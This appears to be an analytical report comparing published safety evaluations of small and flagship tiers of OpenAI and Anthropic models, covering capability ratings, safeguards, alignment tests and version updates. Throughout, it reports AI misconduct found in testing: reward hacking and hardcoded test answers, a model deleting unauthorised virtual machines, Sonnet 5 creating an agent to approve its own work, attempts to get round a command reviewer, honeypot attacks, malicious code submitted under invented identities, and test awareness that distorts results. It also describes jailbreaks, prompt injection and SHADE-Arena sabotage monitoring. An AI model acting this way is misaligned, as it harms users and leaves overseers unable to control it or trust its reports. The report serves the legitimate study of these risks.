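Another problem with that ranking is that OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer on this test, to avoid underestimating a model's knowledge. A model can therefore rank first by refusing more often. For GPT-6 Astra, the adjustment raised the score from 63.3% to 90.0%, the equivalent of 16 questions. Terra and Luna may just have refused more often than Sol.

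The tests for Critical ability in biology give better reason for doubt. In July, OpenAI concluded that none of the three GPT-5.6 models needed a Critical rating, but its tables for these tests include only Sol and earlier large models. In the text, OpenAI gives no argument like the one it made for hacking, so readers must assume that Sol's result applies to Terra and Luna here too.

A model's rank is a poor guide to its score on these tests. GPT-5.5 Pro, the premium version of GPT-5.5, scored 0.0% on one test, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary version. On another, it scored 16.5%, compared with 13.7% for Sol. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had beaten the more expensive Astra on two of four Critical tests, by 0.534 to 0.528 and by 0.463 to 0.45. On a third, the older GPT-5.6 Sol beat them both. Many of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but they don't support a rule that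 the bigger model always does better.

OpenAI's conclusion may still be right even if the small tier sometimes outscores the flagship, as long as it doesn't do so by enough to reach the pass mark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on a test with a pass mark of 30%, and 13.7% on one with a pass mark of 90%. Luna would have to score several times as high as Sol to pass either.

The third test was closer, with a score of 0.529 against a pass mark of 0.600, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Astra all scored between 0.528 and 0.534. To pass, a small tier would have to beat Sol by about 12 times the spread between those four models. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by publishing this reasoning or by running the cheapest of the tests on Luna.

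### When refusals lower a score

OpenAI exempted GPT-6 Luna from the Critical biology tests because Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the High tests. That comparison depends on how OpenAI handled refusals, and OpenAI does not state in its table of Luna's results whether it adjusted the scores for refusals.

The adjustment added 7.3 points to Astra's score on the virology questions and 15.0 points to its score on unpublished laboratory methods. If Luna's scores are unadjusted and it refused about as often as Astra, its adjusted scores on those two tests would be about 56% and 54%. Both are above GPT-5.6 Sol's published scores of 55.5% and 48.0%, though adjustment might raise Sol's scores too. A model that refuses often can look less capable than it is, which matters if someone later finds a way past the refusals.

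OpenAI avoids this problem in the Critical tests by using a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it has not trained to refuse. Testing a helpful-only version of Luna would remove the uncertainty about that model too.

### Capability without willingness to refuse

An inherited rating covers what a model can do, but not how easily someone can get the model to do it. Suppose one model could complete 60% of a harmful project and 2% of attempts to trick it succeed, while another could complete 50% and 27% of attempts succeed. Most attackers would get further with the second model, despite its lower capability score.

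The GPT-6 figures are similar. On the virology questions, Luna scored 49.1% and Astra 55.8%. In OpenAI's jailbreak test on severe biology requests, attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Luna. The test ran without OpenAI's outside filters, so it overstates what a real attacker would achieve. But a small tier with nearly the same knowledge and weaker refusals depends more on its filters, and one can't show that Luna's filters are good enough by arguing from Sol's capability.

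### When the flagship reaches Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for hacking, so OpenAI could not use its flagship's rating to place the cheaper GPT-6 models below that level. It compared them with the previous generation instead. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was below Critical, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. But OpenAI had already retired the long search for flaws that ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models' ratings therefore depend on an older model's result in a test they did not take, as well as their own scores on newer tests. Luna's failure on every recent flaw is fairly strong evidence by itself that it is below Critical.

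The rating for the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna relied on a longer chain of inferences. OpenAI tested a near-final version and judged it similar to July's Luna, whose own result came from July's Sol. Each step is reasonable, since OpenAI added no new training aimed at hacking between the tested version and the released one. But small differences can add up over several steps, so a developer that keeps updating a small tier this way should test it directly from time to time.

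Ratings can also change quickly under one tier name. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol had been rated High less than two months earlier. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. When OpenAI next updates Luna, it will not be able to cite a below-Critical cybersecurity rating from either of the larger GPT-6.2 models.

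### Safeguards by tier

OpenAI requires extra protection for any model rated High, but the protection varies within a family. In GPT-5.6, the main difference is the activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check reviews the content and either blocks it or lets the model continue. OpenAI describes these classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna.

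All three tiers share a filter in which a fast classifier looks for messages about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which checks the answer against OpenAI's rules and can block it. Luna relies on an older classifier from GPT-5.5, which Sol and Terra also use alongside their activation classifiers.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so the difference between them remains. Astra has the most protection:

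| Safeguard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Updated classifier from GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning model that can block answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action against suspicious accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model | Yes, in most uses with tools | Not described | Not described |

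OpenAI says it matches each model's safeguards to its "capability profile". This makes sense for hacking, because Luna is weaker than GPT-5.5 on the puzzles and has a newer version of the classifier that OpenAI considered adequate for GPT-5.5. Terra is stronger than GPT-5.5 and gets the new system. The explanation is less convincing for biology, because OpenAI published fewer separate scores for Luna, and because the small tiers led on one test, even if only by chance.

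Cost may also be a reason, though OpenAI does not mention it. The company has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for every model, and Luna's main selling point is its low price.

OpenAI's approach also assumes that weaker models are safe enough to receive requests that Sol's filters block. Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and they sometimes block honest users too. ChatGPT and Codex therefore offer a button to retry the request on a less capable model. This helps a programmer fixing a bug, but the weaker model's protections then have to hold up against people whose requests Sol's safeguards have just blocked.

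On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole filter system caught 80.6% of the high-risk hacking cases, a lower rate than for biology. OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes many steps, so an attacker who gets past the filter once will usually fail later. If the filter missed 19.4% of harmful hacking steps independently, only 0.7% of attackers would get through three in a row (0.194³ ≈ 0.007). But misses are often related, since a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests without changes, could get past the filter each time. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, and the institute expected to find more.

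Reviews of suspicious accounts also help prevent misuse, but they are less effective when people reach a model through another company, as on Duck.ai. Business customers can choose to attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole customer. The weaker protection particularly affects small tiers, because their low price makes them a natural choice for companies that build free services.

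## Alignment and agent-behaviour tests on small tiers

Alignment tests check for conduct such as lying about work, cheating on a task or deleting files that should have been left alone. A small model may do these things even if it lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. In October 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's main alignment measure, but Haiku showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested, which makes the result less certain. In tests OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved better than Sol in some situations and about as badly in others.

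### What the tests look for

Most of these tests concern agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. Deception includes false reports to the user, such as claiming to have run a check that the model skipped. Sabotage is deliberate damage, usually in secret, to the work or to the developer's safety measures. A model can also cheat on a task (reward hacking) or exceed its instructions, for example by using a password it found. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness, in which the model assumes it may do anything the user has not clearly forbidden.

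A flagship model's good result on an alignment test is weak evidence about a small tier, because these tests measure what a model tends to do, which depends on its own training. Less capable models may even be more likely to commit some kinds of misconduct, since a model that can solve fewer problems has more chances to fake a solution.

One of OpenAI's tests of the GPT-6 family shows that a safety result for one model may not hold for another in the same family. In the test, an agent with a browsing task has no internet connection but can reach a simulated message board, where posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Among runs in which the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol carried out the forbidden actions in 11%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna never did. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for all three models.

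### The automated audit of Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a lighter alignment assessment than it gave its recent larger models, because Haiku did not advance the frontier. The main part was an automated audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested Haiku. Sonnet could write Haiku's system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their output, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A filter was meant to make the scenarios more realistic.

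Sonnet 4.5 also graded the 830 resulting transcripts on 18 criteria, including deception of the user, help with terrorism, excessive praise, attempts at self-preservation and sabotage of Anthropic's safety work. A general measure of misaligned behaviour covered both cooperation with human misuse and harmful actions the model took on its own initiative.

Every transcript received a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, even criteria unrelated to its scenario. A conversation about fraud therefore counts towards the average for self-preservation. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, so they are best used to compare models.

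Haiku 4.5 had the best overall result of any Claude model up to then, slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 and much better than Haiku 3.5. Results on the individual criteria followed the same pattern, with no large differences between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

Some smaller checks covered problems that the main audit might miss. In one, Anthropic used 31 instructions designed to reveal subtle bias. Haiku was shown performance figures for three anonymous models and picked Model B because it had the best results. When the auditor labelled Model A as a Claude model and kept the figures the same, Haiku picked Model A and gave a different reason. Haiku often admitted that it might be biased, and it did not favour Claude when the gap in performance was large.

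Anthropic also gave the auditor 30 open-ended attempts to find anything strange. Most notably, Haiku wrote a simple program that records keystrokes and tended to make nurses female and chief executives male in stories. Anthropic withheld full results for the blackmail, murder and fraud scenarios but said Haiku behaved well almost every time.

Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model could carry out sabotage undetected if it tried. The model receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and must complete both without alerting a monitor. In one scenario, it has to pay a user's debts to friends while sending money to someone the user doesn't owe. Without extended reasoning, Haiku sometimes succeeded, but less often than other recent Claude models. With extended reasoning, it succeeded much less often because the monitor could read its reasoning, which usually revealed the plan.

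### "By this metric, our safest model yet"

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Haiku 4.5 had a statistically significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". Anthropic was more cautious in the system card published alongside the announcement. It wrote that Haiku was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, but that the company was not confident enough in such fine comparisons to claim this firmly.

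The reason for the caution is that Haiku showed clear signs of test awareness in about 9% of the transcripts (roughly 75 of the 830). That rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet 4.5's and over three times Opus 4.1's. In an earlier version of the audit without the realism filter, Haiku's rate was more than seven times Opus 4.1's.

Both of Anthropic's statements can be true. Statistical significance means the difference is unlikely to come from a lucky sample of transcripts. It does not rule out an error that affects the whole test, such as a model behaving better because it has noticed the test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 4% of these scenarios if it believed they were real. If it suspects a test in half of those cases and behaves well in them as a result, the measured rate is 2%. More transcripts would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4%.

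This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic found that Haiku's suspicions of being tested came up mainly in scenarios that used more aggressive methods, which are presumably where bad behaviour is most likely. This is a bigger problem for the comparison with Opus 4.1, where the difference in test awareness is much larger. The choice of grader may also matter, because if Sonnet 4.5 tends to rate conduct like its own favourably, both 4.5 models would look better.

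Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that test awareness was hiding urgent problems. It gave three reasons: an encouraging study of Sonnet 4.5's internal workings, Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in its first two weeks on sale, and Haiku's more limited abilities. Anthropic's confidence in Haiku's alignment therefore rested partly on evidence about a larger model. Anthropic wanted to save studies of internal workings for frontier models, so it did not do one on Haiku.

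Haiku 4.5 scored best on that measure, as claimed, but the qualifier "by this metric" matters. Its large lead over Haiku 3.5 is hard to explain away. The evidence that it was safer than Sonnet 4.5 is much weaker.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Anthropic tested reward hacking separately. One set of tests used difficult coding problems on which earlier Claude models had often cheated, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Anthropic used a grading model to check for cheating, and on some problems it also ran hidden variants of the tests, which a program written only for the visible tests would fail.

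The other set consists of impossible tasks, on which a model can either give up or cheat. Anthropic ran these tasks both with minimal instructions and with an explicit request to report the problem instead of cheating. The table shows how often each model cheated.

| Model | Coding problems, grader's count | Coding problems, hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
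| Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% |
| Opus 4 | 16% | 6% | 85% | 30% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 38% | 33% | 5% |

Haiku 4.5 cheated more than Sonnet 4.5 on the coding problems but much less on impossible tasks without a warning. Anthropic judged the two models about equal on average, but expected Haiku to write code for particular test cases somewhat more often. The comparison with the Opus models on the coding problems is less fair, because Anthropic chose problems on which those models had already cheated.

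The last two columns matter most to a company that writes its own instructions. A request not to cheat cut Sonnet 4.5's rate by more than half, but Haiku 4.5's by only about a quarter. Haiku 3.5 responded far better, cheating only 5% of the time, so a small model can follow this kind of instruction. Haiku 4.5 was clearly worse on this one measure than the model it replaced, although Anthropic found that reward hacking had roughly halved overall.

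### Claude Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, is a mid-tier model, cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic judged that it "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 behaves better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures, but alignment risk also depends on how well a model can act alone and how much access people give it. Anthropic also rated the overall risk from its models as very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model.

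The audit had grown considerably since Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations of each model, based on about 1,450 scenarios. The investigator was a version of a Mythos-class model without safety training, and the judge was Mythos Preview. The investigator could connect the model being tested to real tools on isolated computers, and some scenarios continued real sessions from Anthropic staff.

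Sonnet 5 tested as better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 but somewhat less aligned than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which are more capable and more expensive. Haiku 4.5, by contrast, had done slightly better than the larger models in its family. Sonnet 5 was also more willing than Sonnet 4.6 to obey a company's instruction to deceive users, for example by claiming to be human when asked directly, though this was still rare.

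Anthropic was particularly concerned that Sonnet 5 sometimes got round human approval. It created a second agent to approve its work, or deleted information without seeking the confirmation the user had asked for. This behaviour was also rare, but slightly more common than in more capable models. During training, Sonnet 5 once overwrote a colleague's committed code after reasoning that the changes were not "real".

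Sonnet 5 did better than the larger models on MASK, an honesty test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. Sonnet 5 contradicted its own belief in 3.1% of cases, compared with 6.1% for Opus 4.8 and 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. It was also poor at hiding sabotage in SHADE-Arena, where it mentioned the secret task in its reasoning every time, even when told not to.

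### GPT-5.6: simulations for Sol, one file test for every tier

OpenAI simulated only the Sol tier of GPT-5.6. It predicted that Sol would misrepresent finished work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In the coding simulation, Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, which is level 3 on OpenAI's severity scale of 0 to 4. OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low.

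In one example from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed their working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort. Luna might be less persistent or react differently to a dead end, but the July results for Sol can't establish that.

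OpenAI tested all three GPT-5.6 tiers for accidental data destruction. The evaluators put a user's changes and data into a coding environment, then checked whether the model overwrote them while doing its task. OpenAI had previously relied on extra instructions to make its models careful, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without those instructions.

One score measures only whether the model left the user's data alone, so a model that did nothing would get full marks. A combined score also requires the model to finish the task. OpenAI wrote that larger models generally did better than Terra and Luna at completing complex tasks while avoiding conflicts with the user's changes. A small model can also lose marks by failing the task, so this does not necessarily mean that Luna destroys more data. Someone deciding whether to let Luna edit files needs the two scores separately.

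In September, OpenAI published broader results for all three tiers in the main part of the GPT-6 Astra card. It put the models in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted harmful outcomes, so lower numbers in the table are better. There was always a safe way to finish. The "confirmation policy" in the table is a set of instructions, on by default for users, that tells the model when to ask for approval.

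| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Data leaks, no policy | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
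| Data leaks, with policy | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Among the GPT-5.6 models, Terra did best, and Luna and Sol were close together. The default policy made more difference than the choice of tier. It cut Luna's overall rate by almost two-thirds, to below Sol's rate without the policy. A developer who replaces the policy with weaker instructions could lose much of that benefit. The tests are deliberately adversarial, so the percentages do not measure how often things go wrong in ordinary office use.

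### What the GPT-6 appendix adds

One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol and Luna starts just after an automatic reviewer has blocked a command as unsafe. The model should stop or find a safer method, and it fails if it retries nearly the same command or looks for a way around the reviewer.

Another test uses a honeypot, a tempting target that the model should leave alone. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer in the surrounding test system, which was off limits. It designed the test after an incident that centred on such problems and involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

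The table also includes the message-board test. A dash means that OpenAI gives no figure in its written findings.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round the reviewer | 7.3% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | Some attempts, none successful |
| Attacked the honeypot | 59.6% | 19.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carried out forbidden actions from the message board | 52% | – | 0% | 11% | 0% |

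GPT-5.6 Luna behaved better than Sol in both tests where OpenAI gives figures for the two. Some of the gap in the honeypot test may come from ability, since a weaker model may not recognise the chance to attack. Luna's attacks succeeded about half the time, and Sol's nearly nine times in ten. But Luna also made far fewer attempts, which is consistent with it being less persistent.

GPT-6 Luna had a perfect score on the message board, but it found the board in only 76% of runs, while every other model found it in at least 96%. OpenAI calculated the rates from runs in which the model found the board, so Luna's failures to find it don't improve its score, but they leave fewer runs to judge it by.

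GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were both more honest than their GPT-5.6 predecessors. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, GPT-5.6 Luna misrepresented its work more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. When a search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to admit the problem nearly three times as often as its successor, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 16 times as often as its own. These ratios measure how much each tier improved, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Luna is more honest than GPT-6 Sol.

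In the test of restrictions such as "access denied" messages, OpenAI found that failures fell much more for GPT-6 Luna than for GPT-6 Sol, which improved only modestly.

OpenAI reported many of these results at maximum reasoning effort, so they may not match how Luna behaves when it gives quick answers. The appendix also has no office-software results for GPT-6 Sol or Luna, and its simulation of OpenAI's coding work covers only Sol. Across 50,319 tasks, 42 of GPT-6 Sol's runs were flagged at severity level 3 or above, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less serious flags also fell overall, but flags for moving data where it should not go increased. Luna could have a similar mix of gains and losses that the tests with planted temptations might not reveal.

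Good results in those tests may also not carry over to similar situations. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypot. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated hard hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it wrote harmful code for an open-source project and invented identities to get it accepted. Explicitly banning internet access reduced this to 2 of 500 runs. Luna has the same perfect honeypot score as Astra, but OpenAI reports no comparable outside test of it.

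### Google's Flash models

The automated safety results in Google's Flash cards do not measure whether Flash lies about the work it has done, cheats on a coding task or goes beyond its instructions when acting as an agent. A low rate of policy violations does not rule out these behaviours, because a false claim that all the tests passed, for example, contains no forbidden content.

Anthropic published some results for Gemini 3.5 Flash as an agent, from a contest where people tried to hijack several companies' models through prompt injection. The results measure resistance to attackers, so they provide little evidence of how Flash behaves when nobody is attacking it.

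### When a model notices the test

Test awareness affects most of these results, but it does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In OpenAI's coding simulation, the larger GPT-6 Astra showed signs of awareness in 8.8% of runs, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.6%, and in the original, real conversations it was 0.75%.

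A developer can check whether a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation explains an improvement by excluding the runs that show it. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Sol and still found about 37% fewer severe flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 36% reduction across all runs. This is good evidence that Sol's improvement did not come from recognising the simulation. Anthropic reported no such comparison for Haiku 4.5, although it would have been the most direct check on the "safest model" claim.

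The method removes only runs in which a model states its suspicion. For Sonnet 5, which voiced some awareness in about 6% of transcripts, Anthropic also looked for patterns of internal activity linked to being tested or watched. These patterns clearly distinguished real sessions from invented conversations with simulated tools, but not from tests that Anthropic had built from real sessions. However, when Anthropic asked Sonnet 5 how realistic each transcript seemed, the model could partly tell these tests from real sessions. Building tests from real work seems to help, but a developer can do this only for situations that have already occurred.

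In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because this awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI gives awareness rates for Astra and GPT-6 Sol in its coding simulation but none for GPT-6 Luna, so Luna's perfect honeypot score is harder to interpret.

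## Documentation when a small tier is updated after launch

A safety score applies to the version of a model the developer tested, and developers often change a small tier without renaming it. From August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Luna were in use at once. OpenAI also published three safety documents on GPT-6 Luna in 37 days. Some scores got worse with these updates. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna broke OpenAI's policy more often than the model it replaced. In October, GPT-6 Luna did much worse than GPT-5.6 Luna on a test of whether a model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally.

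### One name, several versions

A company that connects its own software to a model can often choose between a fixed snapshot and a general name that always points to the newest version. A snapshot stays the same, but the developer's later safety results may be for a different version. With the general name, the model can change after the company has tested its product. People who use a chat app usually don't get this choice.

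OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's free default before Luna, in May and June without changing its name, and reported separate scores for the launch version and each update. In long conversations about self-harm, the launch version broke the policy in 16.1% of replies, the May version in 14.8% and the June version in 3.3%. Anyone relying on the launch score in July would have overestimated the failure rate about fivefold.

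### What OpenAI retested in August

GPT-5.6 Luna first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26, when only a small group of trusted partners had access to the model. The full card followed on July 9. On August 6, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT's ordinary chats and left the July versions in Codex and Work. The safety document labels the versions "July" and "August", but both versions of Luna have the same product name. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) called Luna a new model, although programmers were already using an earlier version.

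The table shows how OpenAI dealt with each subject for the August version of Luna.

| Subject | August Luna |
|---|---|
| Harmful content, including images and long conversations | Tested again |
| Stricter standards for users under 18 | Tested for the first time |
| Jailbreaks | Tested again |
| Prompt injection | Described as on par with earlier Instant models, with no score for Luna in the table |
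| Health questions and factual errors | Tested again |
| Biology, High threshold | Tested again; passed three of four pass marks |
| Biology, Critical threshold | Scores for Sol only |
| Hacking | Tested on a near-final version |
| AI self-improvement | Not rerun |
| Safeguards outside the model | Carried over from July |
| Alignment | No results |

OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the August version of Sol had similar abilities to the July version. That is a fair reason for an update aimed at everyday chat, especially since Luna is weaker than Sol. The lack of alignment results is harder to justify, because an update can change a model's behavior without adding new abilities.

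The August version of Luna gave safe answers to 93.7% of severe biology requests and 92.8% of dual-use ones, much the same as before. But the results also leave out how many harmless biology questions the model answered, which OpenAI measured in July, so a researcher can't tell whether the new version refuses more legitimate work.

Test settings can make two versions look more different than they are. On HealthBench Professional, July's Luna scored 55.7 and August's scored 44.1. OpenAI ran the August safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, which is closest to how most people use ChatGPT. That setting probably explains much of the gap, so the lower score is not good evidence that the August update made Luna worse at medicine, though it is a better guide for someone who wants a quick answer from the free app.

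### August's Luna against GPT-5.5 Instant

The table gives the share of safe answers, so higher is better. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant is the one that Luna replaced.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
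| Hate | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.939 | 0.966 |
| Images: extremism | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.930 |
| Images: self-harm | 0.868 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Long conversations: mental health | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Long conversations: emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.965 |
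| Long conversations: self-harm | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.911 |

In the first eight categories, OpenAI found Luna comparable to the June version except on gore, where Luna scored higher. The results for long conversations are more worrying because Luna scored lower on all three subjects. On self-harm, it broke the policy in 8.9% of replies, 2.7 times as often as the model it replaced.

OpenAI acknowledged that Sol's fall on that test, from 0.967 to 0.901, was statistically significant. It did not comment on Luna's fall to 0.911, which is nearly as large. OpenAI added that experiments with real users had found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would investigate the mismatch. Those experiments deserve weight because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, but OpenAI gave no figures for them and did not make clear whether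 they included Luna.

On long conversations about self-harm, Luna scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant but 5.6 points lower than the June version. A card that used only the launch version as its baseline would have shown an improvement, even though the chatbot people were using had just got worse on this test.

Luna also performed worse on requests that include an image. Its failure rate for extremism rose from 1.8% to 7.0%, which OpenAI called a minor regression with low statistical significance. Results in the other three image categories also worsened, by smaller amounts.

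The new tests for users under 18 were more encouraging. Luna's score rose from 0.635 to 0.810 on eating disorders and from 0.725 to 0.857 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Its score on emotional reliance fell slightly, from 0.937 to 0.927. OpenAI called some of these results gains but also reported no statistically significant differences. If a rise of 17.5 points on eating disorders is not significant, the set of questions must be small, and the test could easily miss a real decline of several points.

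Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant on all four versions of HealthBench. Its errors dropped sharply on medical, legal and financial questions, and its factual errors fell by roughly 30% on both fact-heavy conversations and conversations that users had flagged. Sol's factual errors fell by roughly 60% on both of those sets.

Luna scored 0.585 on gore in the July card and 0.865 in the August card. On extremism, it scored 0.981 in July and 0.925 in August. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, and its August tables don't include July's Luna, so these scores don't settle how the two versions compare. A programmer using Codex can't assume that the August gains or losses apply to the version of Luna in Codex.

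### GPT-6 Luna's three documents

The September appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card covered the version of GPT-6 Luna for Work and Codex, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* focused on professional tasks, coding and computer use. OpenAI released a version for ordinary chats on October 8. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported that the new models could build more visual responses. 华尔街见闻 noted that the models in Work and Codex did not change with this release, so GPT-6 Luna now also had separate versions for chat and for work.

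OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published the day before Luna's rollout, covers more than the August document. OpenAI again reported on harmful content, images, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and factual errors. It also added MentalHealthBench and several of the alignment tests from the September appendix, which was an improvement for free users.

The worst result was on emotional reliance among users under 18, where 华尔街见闻 reported that Luna's score fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 to 0.734 for GPT-6. The failure rate on these difficult cases therefore rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. GPT-6 also did worse on some tests of self-harm, gore and sexual content.

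By contrast, OpenAI wrote in September that it had built new protections for under-18s into the training of its flagship, Astra, and that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teen categories, including emotional reliance. A parent who read only Astra's card might have expected the free model to improve as well.

Other results in October were better, or mixed:

| Test | Result for October's GPT-6 Luna |
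|---|---|
| Users trying to override the system's instructions | Resisted 99.79% of attempts |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts; slightly below September's GPT-6 Luna, with largely overlapping margins of error |
| Getting round the automatic reviewer | No cases, against 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Getting round access restrictions | 15.9%, lower than GPT-5.6 Luna and than GPT-6 Sol's 28% |
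| Average answer on HealthBench Professional | 5,289 characters, up from 2,920 |

Luna's 15.9% restrictions result may partly reflect confusion about the test. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI wrote that its models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes use the artificial setting to justify doing what they should not. Most often, a model took the exercise for a prompt-injection test, treated a genuine restriction as an attacker's instruction and ignored it. Such confusion would still be a concern, because a model could make the same mistake with a real "access denied" message.

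Longer answers also affect the health score. In August, OpenAI deducted 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, to stop models from gaining marks by writing longer answers. Under that formula, the penalty for Luna's average answer would grow from 2.7 points to 9.7.

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Luna's High ratings for biology and hacking in October and carried over its safeguards. It published a third document three weeks later. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its cards, lists this document as "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update". The index entry has no summary of what changed or which tests OpenAI reran, and its title does not identify the product or snapshot. A customer therefore cannot tell from the entry whether the update affects the version they use.

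Version numbers would help Luna customers match safety documents to models, which they now have to do by date. When OpenAI updated the middle tier that month, it named the new model GPT-6.1 Terra and included that name in the title of its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so Terra customers can match the two by number. The addendum covers harmful content, agent tasks, jailbreaks, health, factual errors and alignment, including the honeypot test.

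### Change logs and revised cards

OpenAI also edits cards after publication and records the edits in a change log. On September 22, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix. Without those entries, a reader comparing an old copy of the card with the current one might think the model had changed.

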